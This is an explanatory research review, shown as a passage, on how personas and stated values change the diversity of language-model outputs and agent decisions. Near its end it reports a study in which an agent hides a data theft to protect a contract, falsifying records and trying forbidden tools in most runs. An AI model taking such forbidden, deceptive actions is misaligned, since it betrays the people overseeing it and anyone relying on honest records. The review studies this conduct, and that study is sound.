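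If that interpretation is right, an instruction would narrow the answers somewhat whether it named stimulation or conformity. But the diversity scores are for the vectors for particular values, so the link between compliance and narrower answers is an inference. The published averages also combine all ten values, which hides any difference between opposed values.

### Describing a value without naming it

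A simpler explanation is that models repeat words from the prompt. Han and colleagues tested this by rewriting items from Schwartz's questionnaire as instructions that describe behaviour and avoid the value's name and usual keywords. The version for achievement begins "You tend to seek out difficult tasks" and then describes setting demanding objectives. They extracted new vectors from answers to these prompts and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B.

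| Source of vector | Distinct-2 | Length-adjusted distinct-2 | Entropy of two-word runs | Embedding variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value statement | 0.346 | 0.422 | 8.68 | 0.036 |
| Value named | 0.280 | 0.322 | 8.16 | 0.034 |
| Value described | 0.348 | 0.400 | 8.48 | 0.035 |

(The levels differ from those in the earlier table, so only comparisons within this one are meaningful.)

Removing the keywords closed the whole gap in distinct-2, 78% of the gap in its length-adjusted version and 61% in entropy. Han and colleagues call this a slight recovery and conclude that narrowing is a fundamental property of steering by instruction. Their figures support a more moderate conclusion, that the keywords account for most but not all of the lost variety in wording. The tokens favoured by the new vectors were still concentrated, with a normalised entropy of 0.16, compared with 0.14 when the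 prompt named the value and 0.31 when there was no value statement.

This suggests describing the desired behaviour in a system prompt instead of naming the value. The suggestion is tentative because the experiment steered the model with vectors and did not compare ordinary answers to the two kinds of prompt. It is also limited to wording and does not cover, for instance, whether a value statement changes the plans that a coding agent considers.

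### Strong, moderate and absent personas

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring repeated answers under one instruction. The researchers wrote personas of adults with high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms, each in three wordings, and added a condition with no persona. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, described a typical workday in the first person and completed an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The researchers ran each combination of model, persona and wording 50 times and obtained 3,473 usable conversations in total.

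Three models then rated the workday descriptions on an observer's version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona instructions. As a check, five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the models'.

The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, roughly their typical distance from the mean. The "within a model" columns show the average of the seven models' separate standard deviations.

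| Persona | Mean self-report | Self-report spread, all runs | Self-report spread within a model | Observer spread, all runs | Observer spread within a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.19 | 1.88 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 18.50 | 3.99 | 3.28 | 3.82 | 2.58 |
| High | 29.00 | 2.59 | 1.80 | 2.71 | 1.70 |
| None | 14.70 | 4.45 | 2.43 | 1.75 | 0.98 |

Scores varied less under both extreme personas than under the moderate one. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that extreme descriptions give clearer guidance, whereas "sometimes" and "occasionally" leave more room for interpretation. The limits of the scale also contribute, at least for the low persona, because its mean score of 1.22 leaves little room for lower scores.

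Across all runs, the self-reports varied most when there was no persona, but much of that spread comes from differences between models, so it is not clear evidence that any persona narrows the output. Without a persona, the average self-report was 7.9 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 17.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Within a model, the moderate persona gave more variable scores than no persona in five of the seven cases. This comparison slightly overstates the variation under a single moderate instruction, because the persona's three wordings produced different average scores.

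The effect of the extreme personas also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B gave steadier self-reports with no persona than with either extreme. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 did the opposite, and Llama 3.3 70B fell in between. This fits the earlier point that the effect depends on a model's default. Without a persona, the standard deviation of the self-reports was 6.28 for DeepSeek and 0.88 for Claude.

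The spread of observer ratings, by contrast, increased in all seven models under the moderate persona and in six under the high persona. Workday descriptions written without a persona showed few symptoms of ADHD, so their ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale and had little room to vary. The persona introduced a trait that could appear more strongly in some descriptions than in others.

These scores measure the consistency of one trait, so very different stories can still produce a steady score. A story about a teacher who loses the register and one about a lawyer who misses a deadline could receive the same rating. The personas also describe the same symptoms that the questionnaire asks about, so a steady self-report may show little more than that the model followed its instructions. *Answering the persona, not the person* also found little variation between repeated runs, only 12%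 as much as the variation among people that their profiles could not explain.

A persona can also become less steady during a conversation. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had each model talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple follow-up questions. Between turns 6 and 18, the average observer rating of the high persona fell from 17.5 to 14.0, while the standard deviation rose from 2.49 to 3.87. The spread grew in all seven models, although self-reports barely changed. The persona instruction may have had less effect on the text as the conversation went on, but the conversations may also have moved to topics where the symptoms were less likely to appear, and the raters may have judged longer transcripts differently.

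## Sets of personas used to vary ideas and text

A developer who wants varied output can give a model a different persona in each call, such as a shy accountant in one and a boastful chef in the next, and pool the answers. The pool can be more varied than the model's usual output even if each persona narrows its own answers, as in the earlier example of three personas with one fixed answer each. How much a set of personas appears to help depends on whether it is compared with the same model with no persona, the same model with personas picked at random, or people.

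### Persona sets compared with no persona

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared a set of personas with both a neutral prompt and people. They built 32 personality profiles by combining two levels of each of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. They used the system prompt to instruct each model to write as a person with one of these profiles and to let the personality influence its creative choices and tone. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote very short stories, slogans for a new smartphone, and unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a key.

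Their measure starts from crowding, κ, which is the average similarity between pairs of outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the model's crowding with that of people who did the same task without AI:

ρ = (1 − κ_model) / (1 − κ_people)

A score of 1 means the model's outputs are as varied as the human ones. The human samples were 87 stories, 659 slogans from 95 people, and 3,047 object uses from 109 people.

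| Task | Model | Neutral prompt | 32 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.616 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.486 | 0.699 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.446 | 0.724 |
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | 0.179 | 0.927 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.673 | 0.960 |
| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.660 | 0.926 |
| Object uses | GPT-5.4 | 0.526 | 0.507 |
| Object uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.309 | 0.739 |
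| Object uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.645 | 0.766 |

With a neutral prompt, every model's output was less varied than people's on every task. The profiles raised the score in eight of the nine cases, and the small drop in the ninth is within the margin of error. With the profiles, slogans were almost as varied as people's, but stories were still much less varied. In seven cases, the profiles also raised the score more than going from the lowest to the highest temperature Azad and Baten tried.

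Azad and Baten also model how crowding reduces the value of being distinctive. If a language model's crowding exceeds the human level by Δ, and X other people use it for the same task, a user loses a share 1 − exp(−XΔ) of that value. For GPT-5.4's slogans and ten other users, the loss is 96% with the neutral prompt and about 26% with the profiles. These percentages are based on an assumed formula, not on market data.

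The experiment had no control with random or meaningless profiles, so we can't tell whether the personalities mattered or whether any 32 additions to the prompt would have done as well. It is also unclear how much of the gain consists of new ideas, because the model was told to change its style and the neutral and profile prompts were compared only on a general similarity score. The choice of measure can greatly change the score. When Azad and Baten instead grouped object uses by their underlying idea, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.715 with the neutral prompt, not 0.309.

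Persona sets had a smaller effect on wording in a study of synthetic data, which is model-written text used to train other models. Developers have used large collections of personas to make such data more varied. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, using 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas. They assigned a different persona to each prompt, reshuffled the pairs 100 times, and compared the answers with the same model's answers without a persona.

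One of their measures is the compression ratio, or how much software can shrink a text. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower ratio means more variety. They also calculated this ratio for the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech to detect repeated sentence patterns. Because longer answers tend to repeat more, they ran every condition again with a length cutoff, which told the model to use no more words than the human answer to the same prompt, with the limit rounded up to the nearest ten. The results for DeepSeek-V3 were as follows.

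| Measure | No persona | Coarse personas | Detailed personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| Compression ratio, with cutoff | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| Sentence-pattern compression | 5.50 | 5.01 | 4.90 |
| Sentence-pattern compression, with cutoff | 4.95 | 4.78 | 4.71 |
| N-gram diversity (higher is more varied) | 3.15 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| N-gram diversity, with cutoff | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.38 |

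Personas increased lexical diversity (variety of wording) on all three measures, even when the answers had a length limit. But the limit reduced the gain in sentence-pattern diversity from detailed personas by more than half, from 0.60 to 0.24. The limit alone raised n-gram diversity more than personas alone did. Results for Llama-3.3-70B were mixed. Personas lowered its compression ratio from 2.77 to 2.71, but its answers shared more long phrases with one another. Neither model improved on a score meant to capture similarity of meaning, and DeepSeek-V3's answers became more uniform in length.

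These modest effects are consistent with the large ones for slogans, because the two studies pooled different sets of answers. Kambhatla and colleagues calculated each score over answers to 100 different prompts, with one answer per prompt, so much of the variety came from the prompts, with or without personas. Azad and Baten compared many answers to the same task, so differences between prompts could not mask how similar the default answers were.

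Kambhatla and colleagues also compared two sets of human-written instructions with two public datasets in which a model had written the instructions that various personas might give. The persona-based datasets had n-gram diversity scores of 2.00 and 1.51, compared with 2.33 and 2.44 for the human-written sets.

### Detail within personas and distance between them

Kambhatla and colleagues made the coarse personas by keeping only the opening clause of each detailed one. For example, a manager with insights into strategy and press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". As the table shows, the extra detail made little difference for DeepSeek-V3 and practically none for Llama-3.3-70B.

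The answers were also similar in content. When DeepSeek-V3 answered the same prompt under the coarse and detailed versions of a persona, the average cosine similarity was 0.79. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the similarity between two answers under an identical persona or under two unrelated ones. Similarity also rose with the length of the prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that detailed task instructions override the persona. But the correlation is moderate and comes from comparing two versions of the same character, so it mainly supports the narrower conclusion that extra detail about the character matters less when the task is already specific.

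If detail adds little, a developer might do better to choose personas that differ more from one another. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, turned each persona description into a vector and compared two principles for choosing a set S of five personas from a pool of 997.

**Coverage** aims to represent the pool evenly. A persona p counts as covered if some member of the set lies within a distance r of it:

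coverage(S) = share of p in the pool with min_{s in S} d(p, s) ≤ r

The algorithm finds the smallest r at which five personas can cover 90% of the pool. **Dispersion** seeks the edges of the space instead, by making the two closest members of the set as far apart as possible:

dispersion(S) = min d(s, s′) over all pairs in S

Suppose ten personas lie along a line, with eight between 4 and 6, one at 0 and one at 10. Selecting two personas to cover 80% of the pool takes both from the crowded middle. Selecting two for dispersion takes the ones at 0 and 10, which are as different as possible but represent almost none of the others. Similarly, in the real pool, the dispersion set reached 0.5% of the personas at the radius where the coverage set reached 90%, but its closest pair was twice as far apart as in the coverage set.

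Moon and colleagues also created new personas, since a fixed pool limits both methods. One procedure samples personas evenly across regions of the space. In another, called evolutionary, a model rewrites existing personas using written feedback on how close they are to others. Rewrites that land in emptier regions are kept, and the researchers then use the dispersion rule to pick five personas from the enlarged pool. The table compares this evolved set with five random personas and with the task prompt alone, all using Google's Gemma-4-31B. The open-ended questions come from a collection of chat requests.

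| Measure | Task only | Random personas | Evolved personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object uses: spread of ideas | 1.42 | 1.54 | 2.53 |
| Object uses: categories per valid use | 0.288 | 0.331 | 0.431 |
| Object uses: usefulness, out of 5 | 4.30 | 4.28 | 4.08 |
| Open questions: average similarity | 0.946 | 0.864 | 0.798 |
| Open questions: Vendi score | 1.39 | 2.17 | 2.81 |

Random personas are the more demanding baseline, because they separate the benefit of a well-chosen set from the benefit of having any personas. On open questions, random personas produced more than half of the improvement in both measures. They produced only about a tenth of the improvement in the spread of object uses, so nearly all of that gain depended on the design of the set.

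Moon and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing personas, using the same pool and distance measure for both. The answers spread out more in all twelve comparisons when personas were chosen for dispersion, which favors the edges of the pool, than when they were chosen for coverage. The overall relation between the spread of a persona set and the spread of its answers is less certain. For object uses, the correlation was 0.40, with a 90% interval from −0.19 to 0.78.

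Rewording the instruction increased the spread more than any of these persona sets did. A prompt that defined a creative use and asked for one produced a spread of about 5.15 without a persona, twice that of the evolved personas. Adding the evolved personas to this prompt raised the spread to 6.11, but usefulness fell to 3.38, compared with 4.30 for the ordinary task prompt. For a developer who can rewrite the task, personas therefore work better as an addition to a good prompt than as a substitute for one.

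### Evolving prompts by what they make the model do

Two persona descriptions can be far apart as text and still lead to the same answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, therefore measure the distance between outputs instead of descriptions. Their method, SEPO, evolves a set of ten system prompts, which can specify an approach or a style as well as a character. It works in rounds:

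1. A proposer model rewrites existing candidate prompts after seeing what they produced. To keep the search broad, SEPO sorts the candidates into four groups of similar prompts and rewrites the most promising one from each. (It skips this grouping for mathematics problems.)
2. The target model answers five training tasks twice under each new prompt. SEPO discards the prompt if the answers fall below a quality threshold.
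3. SEPO estimates how much each remaining candidate changes the model's behaviour, compared with the default prompt and with every prompt already in the set. To do this, it checks how the probabilities of the same tokens differ under the two prompts.
4. The candidate whose nearest neighbour is furthest away joins the set.

In symbols, the next prompt is the candidate I that maximises

min_{J in A} D(I, J), subject to Q(I) ≥ τ

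where A contains the default prompt and the prompts chosen so far, D is the difference in behaviour, Q is the estimated quality and τ is the threshold. This is the dispersion rule again, with a quality condition and a different kind of distance. The default prompt serves only as a reference point and does not enter the final set. When a user makes a request, the software draws one of the ten prompts at random.

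Chen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with up to 8 billion parameters and four datasets of open questions, creative writing and mathematics. A Gemini model scored quality, diversity and novelty from 1 to 5, where novelty means how much the answers differed from those produced with the default prompt. The averages over all twelve combinations of model and dataset were as follows.

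| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Repeated requests for a different answer | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
| Ten prompts without optimisation | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Ten evolved prompts | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The evolved set scored 1.51 points higher on diversity than the default prompt and 0.42 points lower on quality. Ten prompts that a model wrote without any search achieved about two-thirds of that diversity gain. Evolution added the other 0.48 points and lowered quality by a further 0.20.

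The search produces many more than ten candidates, which might explain its advantage, so Chen and colleagues gave the simpler method the same budget of 640 proposals. On a set of open-ended requests, the evolved prompts still beat ten prompts chosen for their differences in wording, by 1.13 diversity points on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.85 on Llama-3.1-8B. Repeated rewriting accounted for most of the gain (1.08 and 0.53 points). Choosing by behaviour from a fixed list of proposals contributed more to novelty than to diversity.

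Prompts that SEPO had evolved on Qwen3-1.7B also increased diversity on two related models with 30 and 32 billion parameters, by 2.62 and 1.28 points. On mathematics problems, however, Llama-3.1-8B scored lower for diversity with the evolved prompts (2.53) than with the default (2.64). Five judge models agreed less on diversity than on quality or novelty, so the diversity scores are the least reliable of the three. None of these comparisons involves people, so they cannot show whether the evolved prompts bring a model closer to human variety.

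### Variety within each persona

A set's score says little about its members when the set is large. Chen and colleagues split the average difference between two answers into a part from the same prompt and a part from different prompts. If K prompts are equally likely, W is the average difference within a prompt and B the average difference between prompts, then

D = W/K + (1 − 1/K) B

W, the variety within each prompt's answers, counts for 10% of the total with ten prompts and about 3% with Azad and Baten's 32 profiles. Suppose a model's answers without a persona differ by 0.20 on average. If each of 32 personas always gives one fixed answer, and those answers differ by 0.30 on average, the set scores 0.29. That is 45% more varied than the default, even though no persona varies its own answers. A user who gets one persona for a whole session would not benefit, because the set adds variety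 only across users.

In a small study of software for testing chatbots, *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems*, Nakano, Komatani and Takeuchi (2025) had GPT-4o play people whom a chatbot interviews about travel or sweets. They compared 100 generated personas with ten handwritten ones, each used ten times, but did not test GPT-4o without a persona. GPT-4o used a wider range of content words with the generated personas. In a further test, they made half of the generated personas talkative and half concise.

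In the travel interviews, the standard deviation of utterance length was 7.0 words without the talkative-or-concise trait and 18.2 words with it. It was 13.9 within the talkative half and 5.7 within the concise half, so only the concise half varied less than the set without the trait. Roughly two-thirds of the variance in the mixed set comes from the difference between the halves' average utterance lengths, 50.7 and 21.3 words. The concise half varied less mainly because its utterances were shorter. Its standard deviation was 27% of its average length, compared with 25% in the set without the trait. Each half contains 50 different personas, so these figures do not show how much one persona varies when repeated.

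The larger studies give only partial evidence on that question. Azad and Baten collected ten answers per profile for each task, which would be enough for a rough estimate, but they report only the pooled variety. In the main comparison by Kambhatla and colleagues, each persona in a shuffle answers a different prompt, so the scores cannot separate a persona's own variety from that of the tasks.

On the mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that 20 answers had an embedding diversity of 0.071 when they all came from one evolved prompt and 0.101 when they came from ten. Even the single prompt gave more varied answers than the default.

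In the open-question results from Moon and colleagues, the typical persona also made the model's own repeated answers more varied, provided that the reported similarity and difference figures both use cosine distance. With random personas, answers had an average similarity of 0.864, which means an average difference of 0.136. Answers from different personas differed by 0.068 more than answers from the same persona. The overall average can exceed the within-persona average by at most that gap, so the within-persona average must be at least 0.136 − 0.068 = 0.068. For the evolved personas, the same calculation gives at least 0.076. Without a persona, the answers were almost identical, with an average difference of 0.054, which fits the earlier point about narrow defaults.

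## Moral, clinical and analytical decisions under stated values or roles

Decisions usually have fewer possible outcomes than stories or slogans, so their variety is easier to count. But when a model chooses from a list, the list limits the range of answers, and counting the choices cannot show which options the model would have produced without it.

### Adding options to a moral dilemma

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise, which keeps an important aim from each side. The other was a reframing, which changes the conflict itself, for example by bringing in someone the original options leave out. About half the dilemmas come from film plots, and the rest concern AI agents in settings such as healthcare and business.

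In their main prompt, Choi and colleagues asked models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and likely to resolve the conflict. Those criteria might favour the added options, so the researchers also tried four other prompts on 12 models. The table shows how often the models chose either added option.

| Criteria in the prompt | Average of 12 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
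| None (neutral) | 49% | 39% and 64% |
| Ethics only | 52% | 41% and 69% |
| Ethics and feasibility | 57% | 47% and 68% |
| Conflict resolution | 60% | 50% and 69% |

Asking only for an ethical choice had no consistent effect. Seven models chose the added options more often than under the neutral prompt, and five chose them less often. All 12 models chose the added options more often under the feasibility and conflict-resolution prompts. This is unsurprising for conflict resolution, since the added options had to ease the conflict by definition.

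These shares do not measure narrowing. A model that chose at random among the four options would pick one of the added options half the time, so 49% and 60% are both compatible with varied choices. Choi and colleagues also ran most models at temperature 0 and took a majority vote across five prompt wordings, which removes most of the variation between runs.

Who wrote the added options seems to matter more than the stated criteria. Across 15 models, the share choosing an added option was 41% when people had written the options and 82% when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose them at almost the same rate in both cases (60% and 62%). People and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, so the dilemmas may explain some of the gap, but models may also prefer options written in a model's style.

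Choi and colleagues separately tested whether models can think of a good compromise, rather than just recognise one in a list. They asked 13 models to write a compromise and a reframing for each of 164 dilemmas. Crowd workers then compared options from three of the models with options written by people. GPT-5's compromises won 58% of their comparisons and its reframings 68%, against 29% and 24% for the human ones. Because the prompt asked for a third option and specified its kind, the experiment does not show whether the models would look for one unasked. It also does not show whether a stated value would change the options they wrote.

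### Clinical decisions under different chairs

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) directly measured variation between runs. They simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents, which discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. Five agents reported on each case once, and the researchers reused those reports word for word in every run. They changed only the prompts of the deputy and the chair, who makes the final decision.

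The autocratic chair had to decide quickly and dismiss objections. The avoidant chair had to magnify risks, seek more evidence and prefer not to operate. The consultative chair had to ask at least two junior colleagues for their opinions. A fourth chair had no persona and could run the meeting as it chose. Each chair decided every case three times.

| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
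|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Order more tests first | 42% | 48% | 7% | 95% |
| Surgery intended now or later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Cases where all three runs agree | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Full agreement expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' κ) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The paper's title refers to a trade of noise for bias. Noise, the variation between runs of the same case, fell sharply under the autocratic and avoidant chairs. Both also showed bias, a consistent shift away from the decisions of the chair with no persona. The autocratic chair operated immediately 37 percentage points more often, and the avoidant chair 55 points less often. Bai and colleagues did not treat the published treatments as correct answers, so these shifts are not error rates. The personas changed the timing of surgery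 but had little effect on whether the department planned it.

Fleiss' κ compares the agreement between runs with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the agreement rate for runs of the same case, and E is the probability that two decisions drawn at random from all of that chair's decisions match. With no persona, the counts give A = 0.65 and E = 0.495, so κ is 0.31. For the autocratic chair, A rises to 0.90, but κ falls to 0.20 because nearly every decision is to operate, which raises E to 0.88.

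κ is the relevant figure when agreement between runs is taken as a sign of reliability, and it did not rise. A is the relevant figure for narrowing, because a chair that nearly always gives the same answer has low within-instruction diversity. The autocratic and avoidant personas clearly reduced this diversity, and the consultative persona did not.

These results also resemble the earlier example of the French and Japanese personas. Across the 20 cases, the autocratic chair's decisions have an entropy of about 0.34 bits, and so do the avoidant chair's. The two sets pooled together have an entropy of 1.10 bits, almost the same as the 1.09 bits for the chair with no persona. But a hospital that used only one of these personas would still get much less varied decisions.

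Narrower output can omit a relevant diagnosis, as one case shows. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans suggested both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain). With no persona, the chair reached a different decision in each of three runs: surgery, conservative care and more tests. With the autocratic persona, the chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The man's real doctors performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse and they later treated the hydrocephalus.

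The chair's written decisions give some indirect evidence about what it took into account. The autocratic chair ordered 0.7 tests per run, compared with 2.8 for the chair with no persona. It left 72% of the neurologist's warning signs unaddressed, compared with 50% for the chair with no persona. Its plans included a fallback 40% of the time, compared with 98%, but its prompt included an instruction to write short plans without elaborate contingencies.

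Bai and colleagues also tested prompts that described only the chair's personality, without mentioning surgery, tests or how to run the meeting. With the autocratic chair, 77.5% of runs ended in a decision to operate immediately, compared with 15% with the avoidant chair. Much of the shift therefore remained, but the autocratic chair no longer ignored more warning signs, and all its plans had a fallback.

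The personality descriptions also appear to reduce variation in decisions less than rules of conduct do, at least with two runs per case. With no persona, the first two runs of a case differed 40% of the time. For the autocratic chair, they differed 15% of the time with rules and 25% with only a personality. For the avoidant chair, they differed 5% of the time with rules and 35% with only a personality.

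The main shifts persisted when a different model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the chair and deputy in ten of the cases. The autocratic chair chose to operate immediately 30 percentage points more often than the chair with no persona, and the avoidant chair did so 50 percentage points less often. The chair's and deputy's prompts always changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

A job title may influence a model less than an instruction about how to behave. Bai and colleagues cite a simulated cancer meeting in which specialist roles changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) used one-sentence prompts to separate professional role from style, comparing bold and cautious versions of an emergency physician. Bai and colleagues report that style changed how much risk the same model took, and that the effect varied by model.

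### Mixed personas in a team of coders

Giving each agent in a team a different persona might preserve some of the variety that one dominant chair removes. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*. They used qualitative coding, in which researchers label passages of text with categories from a codebook. Pairs of agents labelled 579 passages from online maths tutoring, using categories such as encouragement and guiding feedback. When two agents disagreed, they discussed the passage, and a third agent decided if they still disagreed.

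Each agent had a bold, empathetic or balanced persona. The researchers compared pairs with the same persona and pairs with different ones, using six open models at three temperatures. In four of the models, giving the agents different personas made them less likely to agree immediately, with odds ratios from 0.54 to 0.80. An odds ratio of 0.54 would reduce an 80% chance of immediate agreement to about 68%.

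Most of these disagreements did not last. In the five models with enough failures to agree for analysis, pairs with different personas were no more likely to end without agreement. Their final labels matched human labels just as often. The personas therefore created some variety at the start and delayed consensus, but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Temperature had a more consistent effect. Raising it made immediate agreement less likely in all six models and failure to agree more likely in the five that the researchers could test. In three models, it also weakened the effect of mixing personas.

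Discussion rarely improved accuracy. Among 432 comparisons between a team and a single agent, 70 showed a statistically reliable difference in accuracy, and the single agent did better in 65 of them. The five in which the team did better all came from one model and one category. Every agent had a persona, even if only a balanced one, so the experiment had no no-instruction baseline to compare personas with.

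### The values behind moral judgements

A model can reach varied decisions while giving the same few reasons for them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasons people and models give for their judgements on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In one, a supervisor writes up her younger sister, a 16-year-old cashier, for breaking a rule the cashier did not know about. The researchers collected 51,776 human judgements and asked ten models from six families for as many judgements on each dilemma as people had given.

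They then used a classifier to find the values mentioned in each explanation, and grouped the 3,783 different expressions it found into 60 values such as autonomy, loyalty and privacy. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, compared with 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Russo and colleagues do not report how many of the 60 values the models and people each used, but their percentages show roughly how concentrated the mentions were. The models' mentions were as concentrated as if they had used about ten values equally often. For people, the equivalent number is between roughly 37 and 46, depending on how the remaining mentions were spread across the less common values.

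The gap between models and people is smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of the values averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. If 1 means that all 60 values are equally common, these averages are equivalent to about seven equally common values for models and ten for people. Much of the larger overall gap would then come from people using different values for different dilemmas while the models reused the same ones.

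The task probably affects diversity too. Choi and colleagues sorted the values in reframed options into 16 broader categories. For the dilemmas based on films, their percentages give an effective number of categories of 8.2 for human writers, 7.3 for GPT-5 and 9.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the dilemmas facing AI agents, the numbers are 11.9, 9.0 and 9.2. Models were much closer to people when they had to propose a new course of action, although fewer categories also leave less room for a gap.

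Russo and colleagues tried to broaden the models' reasons by giving them sampled value profiles. The method works as follows:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations. These shares form a general distribution, G₀.
2. For each topic t, fit a distribution G_t ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of shares that add up to 1, and α controls how closely they follow G₀. The researchers set α to 10, which allows moderate differences between topics.
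3. For each human judgement on a dilemma, draw a profile of values and weights from the distribution for its topic.
4. Put the profile in the prompt as 60 values with weights from 0 to 1, and tell the model to base its judgement entirely on them.

The profiles reduced the share of the ten most common values from 81.6% to 51.3%. They also raised average entropy from 0.46 to 0.52, a little over halfway to the human level. With profiles, the proportion of models that found the behaviour acceptable differed from the proportion of people who did by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for a panel of different models without profiles.

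The models mentioned a wider set of values, but this is weak evidence that they reasoned more broadly. The prompt named the values, and a model can repeat a word without using it to reach a judgement. Naming a value in a prompt also affected word choice in the experiments by Han and colleagues, where it narrowed the vocabulary. Russo and colleagues built the profiles from the same human explanations they used for the comparison, which makes some improvement likely. Each answer also came from a different profile, so the wider mix does not show that any one profile produced more varied reasons.

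Demographic personas did not have the same benefit. When the researchers assigned models an age and gender sampled from the forum's users, the average gap from human judgements was 29 points, compared with 25 points for GPT-4o-mini with no persona. Profiles based on six broad moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, did not improve on the existing methods either, so the detail in the 60-value profiles seems to have mattered.

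### Ethical frameworks for agents

Newer models also favour a few ethical frameworks by default. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) asked five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to label their moral judgements with one of six frameworks. At least 75% of the labels were utilitarian (based on consequences) or deontological (based on duties and rules). A prompt that names a framework is therefore given to a model that already favours two of the six.

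*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such prompts affect what agents do. In one of its 16 scenarios, an agent discovers a data theft, but reporting it would endanger its company's $1.2 billion contract. The agent has six tools, three that comply with the rules and three that violate them. The misalignment rate is the share of runs that end with a violation such as falsifying the records.

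The rate was 70.3% with no ethical framework, 98.7% with a utilitarian one, 92.9% with virtue ethics and 65.6% with a deontological one. The utilitarian prompt explicitly allowed flexibility about rules, and the virtue prompt listed loyalty, reliability and obedience as the virtues to follow, so an agent that violated the rules for its company could have been following its prompt. The prompts are therefore a poor test of ethical theories, but they show that a stated ethic can push an agent towards one outcome.

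The rates pool all 16 scenarios, so they do not show how much the agent varied when it repeated one. A rate of about 70% could mean that the agent violated the rules in seven out of ten runs of every scenario, or that it always violated them in 11 scenarios and never in the other five. The rates also do not show how many of the six tools the agent considered before choosing.

The direction of the effect also depended on the environment. In the main experiment, the simulated system warned the agent about violations but allowed them. In another experiment, it blocked the agent's attempts to use forbidden tools. Wang and colleagues sorted the runs into four types: an immediate violation, a violation after a forbidden preparatory step, a forbidden step without a final violation, and no forbidden step. The table shows the results with blocking, including the entropy across the four types.

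| Framework | Misalignment rate | Entropy across four types of run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 1.50 bits |
| Utilitarian | 56.8% | 1.98 bits |
| Deontological | 71.9% | 1.48 bits |
| Virtue | 69.9% | 1.83 bits |

When the system used blocking, the utilitarian prompt lowered the misalignment rate by 23 points and made the four types of run almost equally common. When the system only gave warnings, the same prompt reduced the entropy from at least 1.58 bits to at most 1.10 bits. The same ethical instructions can therefore widen an agent's range of behaviour in one environment and narrow it in another. All these results come from one model, Qwen3-235B, so they do not show which effect is more common.

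## Agents choosing steps on websites and in apps

The trajectory of an agent on a website or in an app is the sequence of actions it chooses during a task, such as searching, clicking or applying a filter. Two agents can buy the same shoes by different trajectories if one compares ten pairs first and the other clicks on the first result. Researchers who record these actions can therefore detect variety that a list of purchases would not show.

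In a 2026 experiment, web agents whose instructions stated a value took more steps than agents without one. In another experiment that year, app-testing agents with a persona repeated themselves more than an agent without one, but found more bugs.

### Web agents with values or preferences

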